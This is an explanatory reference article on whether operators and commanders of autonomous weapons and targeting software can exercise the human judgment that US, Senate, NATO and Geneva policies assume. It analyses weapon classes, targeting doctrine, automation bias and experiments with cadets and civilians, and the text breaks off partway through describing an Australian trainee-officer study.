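# Whether operators of autonomous weapons can exercise the judgment that human-control policies assume

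## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the points at which a person decides

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by its operator, the person who runs or supervises it. Guns that defend warships against incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, and some attack drones now do too. Military policies on these weapons generally require people to exercise judgment over the use of force. Whether people can do that depends on what they know, how much time they have, how many decisions they face and how they respond to a machine's advice.

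Air-defence crews have especially little time to judge whether a weapon has chosen the right target. The Patriot, a US ground-based missile system, has an automatic mode in which it fires on whatever its software classifies as a threat unless the crew intervenes. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a paper from a committee of academics who want limits on robotic weapons, attributes the errors to the demand for a fast veto. It argues that people who can only veto an attack, and have only moments to do so, tend to suppress doubt and ignore the absence of evidence that ought to be there. Two shootdowns are too few to establish this general tendency, but they illustrate the difficulty of recognising a machine's targeting error in time to stop it.

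### Three classes of weapon

The usual vocabulary comes from the United States. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a directive that dates from 2012, classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the sophistication of the technology matters much less, so a fairly simple weapon can count as autonomous and a very advanced one as semi-autonomous. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

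The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, is an autonomous weapon with no supervisor. It detects enemy radar emissions and attacks their source. Whoever launches it chooses the area and the moment but not the particular radar. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US definition and cites the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as a newer example. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as an autonomous munition that can operate where jamming has cut the radio link.

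An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator watches it work and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on US warships, is one when its crew runs it in automatic mode and monitors it. According to the U.S. Navy, it detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. RTX, which makes the Phalanx, says on its page *Last line of defense* that operators of the Block 1B version can visually track and identify a target from control stations before the gun fires. An incoming missile may not leave them enough time to do so.

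Semi-autonomous weapons engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. They can still automate tracking, cueing, the timing of the shot and the final approach. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries a warhead, were semi-autonomous because an operator flew the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. Many "fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous, including some that lock on to a target only after launch. A missile of this last kind homes in on whatever its seeker finds when it switches on, so the operator's choice of target holds only if the crew has good information and has followed procedures that make it likely that nothing else is in view.

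People in the field often describe the three classes by whether the human is out of the decision "loop" (autonomous), on it (operator-supervised) or in it (semi-autonomous). The same hardware can be operator-supervised or semi-autonomous depending on how a force chooses to run it. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use.

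The term "specific target group" is also hard to apply. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether anyone has selected those tanks.

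### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes or ranks targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. It does not fire weapons itself. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) found it in use in every US regional command. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, US commanders stress the difference between AI that supports the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it.

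Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, thinks the distinction between decision-support systems and weapons is falsely reassuring. People treat the software's mistakes as harmless because they assume a human check will catch them, yet in recent wars such systems have moved into selecting and nominating targets. CSIS goes further and argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. The distinction still matters for interpreting evidence, because findings about decision-support systems do not automatically hold for operator-supervised weapons. Someone must act on a decision-support system's nomination for it to have any effect, while an operator-supervised weapon acts unless someone stops it.

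Decision support puts the most pressure on human judgment when it is used at large scale. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign, with AI tools helping to manage the data. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each approval, since many people share the work and staff can prepare target lists well before a war. The previous head of US Central Command told ABC 17 News that the command had built a system for striking more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. When that report appeared, the Pentagon was investigating a US strike that had hit an elementary school, and it was not clear whether AI had played any role in the error.

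### From planning to damage assessment

An attack involves a sequence of decisions by different people, although discussions of human control tend to picture one person and one trigger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, divides this sequence into six phases. Suppose the target is an enemy radar beside a block of flats.

1. The joint force commander, who leads all the forces in the operation, sets objectives and guidance: which targets have priority, what counts as identification, who may approve what.
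2. Staff study the enemy's air defences, work out what the radar contributes to them, and nominate it as a target.
3. Specialists compare the weapons that could destroy the radar and estimate the effects of each, including harm to the people in the flats.
4. Planners put a draft target list before the commander, who approves it, rejects it or changes it. Units then receive their orders.
5. The units plan their missions and carry them out. Before striking, they confirm that the radar is where the plan puts it and that the reasons for attacking it still hold.
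6. Analysts assess the damage and may recommend another strike.

Some targets, such as a mobile launcher that comes out of hiding in the middle of an operation, appear too late for the list. For these, staff use a faster sequence within the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The check against the law of war and the rules of engagement comes at the "target" step. Where a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the doctrine allows much shorter coordination and approval. The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Amoussou (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that the new version opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, so some of these steps may have changed.

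At four points in this sequence, a person may decide whether force goes ahead and on what terms. The commander authorises the use of the weapon, and the operator runs it.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Where a person still makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the weapon's limits (kinds of target, area, duration) | Commander, on staff advice | All three classes |
| Activating the weapon | Commander authorises, operator carries out | All three classes |
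| Approving a particular target | Commander for planned targets; operator or a commander with delegated authority for targets that appear later | Semi-autonomous weapons, and any strike that begins with a nomination from decision-support software |
| Stopping an engagement | Operator | Operator-supervised weapons; other weapons only if they have a working link and a way to abort |

With an autonomous weapon, the commander largely makes the third decision as part of the first. The commander approves a description, such as "radars of this type, in this valley, until noon", and the weapon's sensors and software determine which objects match it. If no one supervises the weapon, activation is the last decision a person makes, and no one examines anything about the valley that the commander failed to foresee.

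Some writers see no defect in that. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) argues that no rule of the law of war requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or to weigh harm against advantage. It holds that the law governs the effects of decisions to attack, and that people can comply by judging well when and where to use a given weapon. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) likewise places critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, each influencing the others. The argument is sound, but it makes compliance with the law depend entirely on the first two decisions, when the commander knows least about what the weapon will encounter.

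### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The person must judge whether an attack complies with three duties in the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out a strike to take every feasible step to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* summarises a session in which a US Air Force lawyer listed these three duties, along with military necessity, as guides to whether to use force at all.

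In some places, distinction is nearly a recognition task. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, contrasts the open sky, where little can confuse a sensor, with a street in a city at war. A child crouching at the roadside there might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Recognising a child is not enough, because distinction also depends on what the child is doing and why.

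Judging proportionality differs from recognising a target, even in principle. If the software identified the radar beside the flats with complete certainty and correctly predicted that six residents would die in the strike, that would still not settle whether the attack was lawful. If the radar is guiding missiles against aircraft that will arrive within the hour, a commander might reasonably judge the strike proportionate. If the enemy has run out of missiles and the radar is now close to useless, the same six deaths would be excessive. The sensor image and the casualty estimate are identical in both cases, but the value of the military gain is different, and someone has to weigh that value against the lives without a common unit. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*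 describes many of the rules on targeting as open-textured and highly dependent on context.

Armed forces use numbers such as the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure for expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from higher up. Dorsey fears that in practice such thresholds turn a judgment into arithmetic that commanders merely rubber-stamp, and that software will speed this up by producing estimates that look like optimised answers. Formally, the threshold determines only who must approve the strike, and a commander whose strike falls below it must still decide whether six deaths are too many for this radar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise say that where civilians may die, the decision to strike does not rest "solely" on a numeric process. A good estimate helps the commander assess the expected civilian harm. Software could also be programmed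 to weigh that harm against the military advantage, but it would apply weights that somebody had chosen beforehand, without knowing about this radar or these flats.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Many of these decisions now begin with a machine's output, so they depend heavily on how people treat it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and they distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice. For example, the software labels a van as a rocket launcher, and the operator approves the strike although the video shows ladders on the roof. An error of omission is missing something the machine failed to flag, as when an operator receives no alert and doesn't notice an ambulance driving into the target area.

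Dorsey illustrates automation bias with target lists so long that staff skip verification because they don't have time. This is overload, which is a related but different problem. More training in scepticism would not help an analyst who already distrusts the list but has no time to check it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing: rejecting a machine's advice even when it is accurate enough to follow. A commander who has seen one false alarm might switch off a warning system that still outperforms the lookouts. This can also do harm, because people make mistakes when no AI is involved. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, Ramos had radio intercepts and reports from snipers and a machine-gun team that all indicated the same enemy movement, and he authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes handing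 such decisions to machines, but thinks that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome.

Calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. For example, an operator's software might nominate targets correctly 98 times in 100 over open desert and 70 times in 100 in a town. A well-calibrated operator accepts most nominations quickly in the desert and examines each one closely in the town. An operator who only glances at nominations in both places is badly calibrated, even if a glance is enough in the desert.

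## What national and international policies ask of human judgment

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind armed forces whatever weapon they use. Policies on autonomous weapons also call for people to exercise judgment over what the weapon does. The fullest of these policies are a directive of the US Department of Defense, provisions that a Senate committee approved in June 2026, and a draft text from negotiations in Geneva. None of the three defines that judgment, and they differ in whom they oblige and how firmly.

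### The Pentagon's directive

The central rule of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is that the Department of Defense must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule covers design, a weapon can meet it even if its operators never think about a target.

A separate clause requires whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive comes closest to imposing a duty to exercise judgment where it reprints the department's ethical principles for AI. Under the first, personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI. Because the principles concern AI, they may not cover older automatic guns.

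The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, however, Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver.

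The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government called it "a flexible term" in an August 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between types of warfare, and even between functions of a single weapon. The Service adds that human judgment over the use of force means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

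The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. Such a requirement would rule out autonomous weapons as the directive defines them, and the directive lets the Defense Department develop and field them after a review. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office behind the 2023 update, told reporters at the time that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

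A Pentagon official nonetheless described the policy in stronger terms in June 2026, telling the news site NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That phrase usually means that an operator selects every target or target group, but the directive allows weapons for which nobody does. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is much less reassuring.

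The rules on interfaces are more concrete. The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators readily understand, for example because it clearly shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These three requirements all concern the machine, so an interface could meet them while showing the operator the weapon's mode, ammunition and radio link but nothing about the people near the target.

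The armed services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review training periodically to make sure that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Certification covers only operators, although the commander exercises most of the judgment when a weapon is unsupervised.

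Weapons must also undergo realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. Many autonomous weapons then need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the Department of Defense has demonstrated that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment. The department requires this kind of demonstration only at this review, and not every weapon has to pass it. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review, but not the underlying rule on design.

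Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, not people. The Phalanx gun is one example. The exemption is understandable, since navies have decades of experience with such guns and an incoming missile is a narrow kind of target. But it means the review's check on human judgment does not cover the weapons that leave an operator the least time.

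The directive changed little from its 2012 predecessor. Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed. The group accepted that the department was serious about having rules and procedures, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

### Revisions in Washington

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. The new version must account for rapidly changing AI capabilities, respect the chain of command and fit a broader policy of adopting AI faster. The Pentagon must then review it every year.

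The memorandum never mentions human judgment. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Someone watching a screen with an off switch might meet this requirement, which is weaker than the 2023 directive's. But the memorandum does not order the department to drop the existing phrase about human judgment.

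The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so it is unclear whether the wording on judgment has changed. It may have issued one internally, as it did with the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, objected to the timetable in a letter of June 12. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, Gallego doubted that anyone had sufficiently analysed how the changes might increase the risk to US troops. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which host countries might withdraw access to their bases. Horowitz is less worried, and told NOTUS that the armed forces will put reliability first in any case. That is a plausible check on weapons that malfunction, but a weaker one on weapons that work as designed and leave nobody time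 to think. Horowitz also suggested that Congress could write into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

Amoussou reports that existing targeting rules require a human operator to initiate each action, whereas the new doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts some steps of the targeting process while a person supervises. For those steps, the person's role would change from starting the work to stopping it if something looks wrong. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the new doctrine, because software could begin a search or draft a target nomination without deciding what to strike.

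Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on June 10. The bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This wording keeps the undefined term "appropriate" but changes the duty. The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow judgment, while the Senate bill would make the department responsible for whether people actually exercise it.

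The committee's draft also lists what the weapons must have:

- a way for human operators to supervise them;
- methods for intervening or terminating;
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

NOTUS found that the bill nevertheless does not detail what human judgment would look like. That seems right, because every item on the list is a feature of the equipment. A crew could have all of it and still approve every target without scrutiny. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Its one absolute prohibition was on letting them make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

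The House Armed Services Committee's version would widen the scope of the directive, which applies only to weapon systems and so excludes software that merely proposes targets. It would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including software for developing targets and matching weapons to them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, who called this a "big change". Clark worries that it is almost impossible to trace how an AI system reached a plan, whereas a planning staff producing the same plan has built-in checks because many specialists take part. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favours oversight but expects the restrictions to be hard to loosen promptly as the software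 improves.

Both texts were committee proposals at that stage. The Senate bill had yet to reach the floor when NOTUS reported on it.

### The Geneva draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2017 they handed the work to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The forum decides by consensus, so any one state can hold up a result.

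The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), dated December 18, contains the wording the group had provisionally agreed on by then. The draft has no legal force. Its preamble provides that no part has reached consensus until the whole text has, and it leaves open what kind of instrument might include the wording. The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. It would therefore cover a weapon sent to look for radars of a certain type in a certain valley until noon.

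Paragraph 6 of section III contains the central standard, that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The US standard mentions only judgment. Adding control matters because a commander can weigh everything carefully and still launch a weapon that strays off course. Judgment is needed too, since an operator with a reliable abort switch may never look at the screen.

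Paragraph 7 lists measures that states should take to secure both:

- **A.** Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations, especially as regards the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.
- **B.** Ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
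- **C.** Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning in real time.
- **D.** Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **E.** Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The "and/or" in measure D weakens it considerably, because a weapon that shuts itself down after an hour would comply even if no person could stop it during that hour. Measure E may be stricter than it looks. Read literally, its restriction to military "objects" would stop states from aiming autonomous weapons at anyone, including soldiers.

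The verbs also differ in strength. The GGE on LAWS wrote that states "must" ensure individual accountability, and that it is "prohibited" to use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It used only "should" for the measures in paragraph 7. Paragraph 6 uses "is needed", which a government could read as either a duty or an observation. If states adopted this draft unchanged as a treaty, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would probably protect human judgment more than the paragraph about human judgment would, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do could not lawfully use it.

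Section IV covers the weapon's whole life cycle. Under paragraph 4, states should make sure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, through realistic testing and training for operators and the chain of command. Under paragraph 6, a single line, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The US directive has no equivalent, since the only bias it mentions is unintended bias in the AI. But the Geneva paragraph specifies no measures, and it covers only half of the calibration problem, because it would not help an operator who wrongly dismisses sound warnings.

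About 30 countries have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but as of March 2026 the US government did not support one. Russia has resisted binding rules. Any of the December 2025 wording may still change.

Other governments use shorter formulas, several of which appear in The Cove, an Australian Army website. British forces operate under "appropriate human oversight", a phrase from a November 2024 military publication. The UK Ministry of Defence's wider policy is "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for AI in defence, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The State Department issued the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November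 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Endorsement is a political commitment and creates no treaty obligation.

### Five conditions for judgment

None of these texts explains what conditions a person must meet for a decision to count as judgment, but their clauses presuppose several. The five listed below are this reference's own interpretation, and no government has adopted the list. In the examples, the person is deciding whether to strike the radar beside the flats.

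**Knowing the system** means understanding what the weapon or software can do and where it tends to fail. If a weapon's seeker sometimes mistakes a civilian weather radar for a military one, someone who has never learned this cannot take the risk into account, however carefully they think. The US rules on training and paragraph 4 of section IV in the Geneva draft both assume that people can acquire such knowledge.

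**Knowing the situation** means having the relevant facts about the target, its surroundings and the reason for attacking it. A person who doesn't know that the enemy is out of missiles will overestimate the military advantage of the strike. The Geneva draft assumes this knowledge when it calls for a human to assess the legal obligations. So does the US rule that people must use weapons in accordance with the law of war, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without facts about both.

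**Having time** means being able to take in those facts and decide before the weapon acts. The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon assumes the operator has enough time to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. An operator who needs ten seconds to recognise an error but has only four cannot intervene in time, even if the abort button works. The Geneva clause on timely deactivation makes the same assumption.

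**Being ready to refuse** depends on a person's attitude and the pressure they are under. An operator who would approve any nominated target exercises no judgment. Automation bias can cause this, as can a superior who expects a certain number of strikes a day. The Geneva line on automation bias addresses part of the problem. The US directive's requirement of "appropriate care" presupposes that the operator would hold back if the facts called for it.

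**Being able to make a refusal effective** means that the attack stops when the person says no. This requires a working link, an abort function that acts in time, and the authority to use it. The deactivation clauses in both texts presuppose this ability.

Unless a person meets all five conditions, it makes little sense to speak of judgment at all, but a person who meets them may still decide badly. How hard each condition is to meet depends on the decision. A commander who sets a weapon's limits the day before an attack has plenty of time and can refuse by not launching, but has to judge a situation that does not exist yet. An operator supervising the same weapon may see the situation well but have almost no time to decide.

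| Condition | Department of Defense, directive of 2023 | Senate committee text of 2026, as the Arms Control Association reports it | GGE on LAWS, draft of December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing the system | Certified training for operators; operators and commanders must understand capabilities and limits; readable interface | Monitoring data for the people in control; no training rule reported | Testing, training and guidance on capabilities and limits; understandable interfaces |
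| Knowing the situation | No rule on what operators must see of the target or nearby civilians; presupposed by the duty to follow the law of war | Monitoring data, but no reported rule on what it must show | Human assessment of legal obligations; effects that people can anticipate; no rule on what they must see |
| Having time | No minimum; presupposed by the definition of operator-supervised weapons | No minimum reported | No minimum; "timely" deactivation; limits on the number of engagements |
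| Being ready to refuse | No specific provision; presupposed by "appropriate care" | No specific provision reported; presupposed by the duty to ensure that people exercise judgment | Measures against automation bias, without naming any |
| Making a refusal effective | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Methods for intervening or terminating; manual control | Timely deactivation, or a weapon that deactivates itself |

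The policies are most specific about ensuring that operators understand the system and that their refusals take effect. A defence ministry can largely provide for both in advance through training and engineering. Understanding the situation, having enough time and being ready to refuse depend much more on what happens during the attack, and the policies mostly assume that the operator will manage all three.

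The Pentagon could fairly reply that a directive covering every weapon is the wrong place for such details. The Pentagon leaves them to the rules of engagement, tactics and training for each weapon, many of which are not public. Where the table shows no provision, the general policy sets no standard, but the crew of a particular weapon may well have one.

Even the provisions on stopping a weapon can fail when it is out of contact with its operator. Under its ethical principles for AI, the Department of Defense must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but an unsupervised drone beyond radio range cannot receive that command. The directive also requires a weapon to break off an engagement or request further operator input if it cannot complete the engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended. Out of contact, the drone can only break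 off, and to do that it must detect that something is wrong. It can check its position and the time, but it may be unable to detect that families have moved into a building that was empty when the commander approved the attack.

### The dispute over flexible wording

The American, British, NATO and Geneva formulas all use "appropriate" or "context-appropriate". The main argument for such wording is that no single level of human control fits every weapon. If a person had to approve each target, a warship under attack from several missiles would have to either give up using its Phalanx in automatic mode or have its crew approve targets faster than they could look at them. A rule loose enough to allow the Phalanx's automatic mode would give the same freedom to a drone hunting vehicles in a crowded city.

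Technical change is another reason to avoid fixed rules. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. According to Horowitz, the 2023 directive's drafters wanted it to adapt to new technology. The United States has also argued on humanitarian grounds, in a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If so, requiring more human involvement everywhere would sometimes lead to more deaths. But the effect of automation depends on the weapon and the place, and the US government was defending its own policy.

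Vague wording probably also helps diplomats, since governments that disagree about what control requires can accept the same sentence. Critics dislike this because agreement on a phrase does little to constrain states that read it in incompatible ways.

The case against flexible wording is that it gives a reviewer nothing to test. The Arms Control Association notes that the American phrase has lacked a clear definition. Two officials reviewing a weapon could agree on every fact about it, its crew and its intended use, yet disagree about whether giving its supervisor eight seconds to stop an engagement allows an appropriate level of human judgment. The directive gives them no way to settle the disagreement, and both work for the department that wants the weapon. Investigators would also lack a standard after an accident. Had the directive applied to the Patriot crews of 2003, investigators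 could not have used its central phrase to decide whether a few moments to veto a launch were enough.

The required level of human judgment does have to vary from weapon to weapon, but that is no reason to leave it unstated for a particular weapon in a particular use, just as roads can each have their own speed limit. A defence ministry could keep "appropriate" in its general policy and require every weapon programme to write down, before testing, what the word means in its case: how many seconds the operator will have, what information will be on the screen, and how many engagements one person may supervise at once.

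The Department of Defense already accepts this approach for machines. Under the directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum risk and reliability thresholds for the performance of autonomy in weapons. The same official must work with the department's chief AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the AI ethical principles into practice, and the first of those principles is that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care. On paper, the department has therefore given someone the job of making human judgment testable, at least where AI is involved. The Geneva draft is partly testable, since an inspector could check a limit on area, duration or number of engagements once a commander had set one, but could do little to check terms such as "adequately" or "timely".

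Written thresholds also have drawbacks. An enemy who learned that one operator may supervise at most six engagements could send seven missiles. Reviewers could keep the figures secret, but then the public couldn't check them. Crews might also wait out a required ten seconds and then approve as they would have anyway, so meeting a minimum time would not prove that anyone had used judgment. A system that allowed only half a second would still fail the test for good reason, because an operator can't weigh a decision that quickly.

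## Whether operators defer to machine advice or reject it

Having time to decide helps little if a crew approves whatever the machine recommends. Human-control policies assume that operators will reject the machine's advice when the facts call for it, but many lawyers and ethicists expect that they won't. Four recent experiments tested how people use a machine's advice when making a military decision. All four studied decision support, so no participant supervised a weapon that chose its own targets.

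The results seem to contradict one another. Civilians changed their answers in most cases where a robot's advice contradicted them, although the advice was random. American cadets rarely let wrong advice change their minds, Australian trainee officers showed no measurable response to labels on their screens, and Israeli military personnel trusted software less than they trusted human analysts. Whether people could see the evidence for themselves probably explains much of the disagreement.

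### When people can check the advice

The American experiment reuses a test from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. (Michael Horowitz headed the Pentagon office behind the 2023 directive.) Respondents judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Five rounds were easy. In the harder ones, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

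In most rounds an adviser then offered its own identification, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and the most experienced fell in between. They liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The result for the most experienced group is weak evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Respondents were placed in that group mostly because of the experience and familiarity they reported.

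The survey's designers saw no reason to think that soldiers would identify aircraft differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) checked this assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who had volunteered from a compulsory international relations course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

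Cadets switched to a wrong answer less often than the young civilians did, in 3.9% (20 of 516) of the easy rounds with AI advice compared with 9.0% (143 of 1,592). But the advice was right in about half of those rounds, so it could not have misled anyone in them. Kahn and colleagues therefore also modelled only the 870 rounds across both groups in which the AI was wrong. The predicted rates for those rounds are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, and they better measure how often a machine's error changes someone's mind.

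Even these figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include people who had already made the same mistake and so had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, barely better than chance. If both groups were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice contradicted cadets about 200 times and civilians about 410 times. On that rough estimate, cadets switched to the wrong answer one time in ten and civilians one time in three, though many of the civilians were probably giving up a guess.

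Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, which they define as rejecting correct advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Most of these cases were almost certainly rounds in which participants were already right and kept their answer after the AI agreed. The paper does not state whether it counted such rounds as rejections, but the arithmetic implies that it did. There were 229 cases of aversion among cadets, and the AI can have been right in only about 258 of their 516 rounds. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine-tenths of those 258 rounds. These figures therefore give no real support to the paper's finding that people discounted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

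Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young civilians hardly distinguished between these descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behavior as a sign of good calibration. Favoring the well-tested adviser was sensible, but the description was no guide to accuracy in this experiment, because both advisers were wrong equally often.

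The two groups differ in more than profession. The cadets were Americans, mostly men, tested in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The cadets' advantage remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for sex, age, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Military training may explain the advantage, but the experiment did not vary training.

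For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues filmed role players and showed the footage to 81 trainee officers. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip, which lasted about 20 seconds, a stranger approached and produced an object towards the end. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees' orders were to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. They fired by clicking a mouse, and if they did nothing, the clip ran out.

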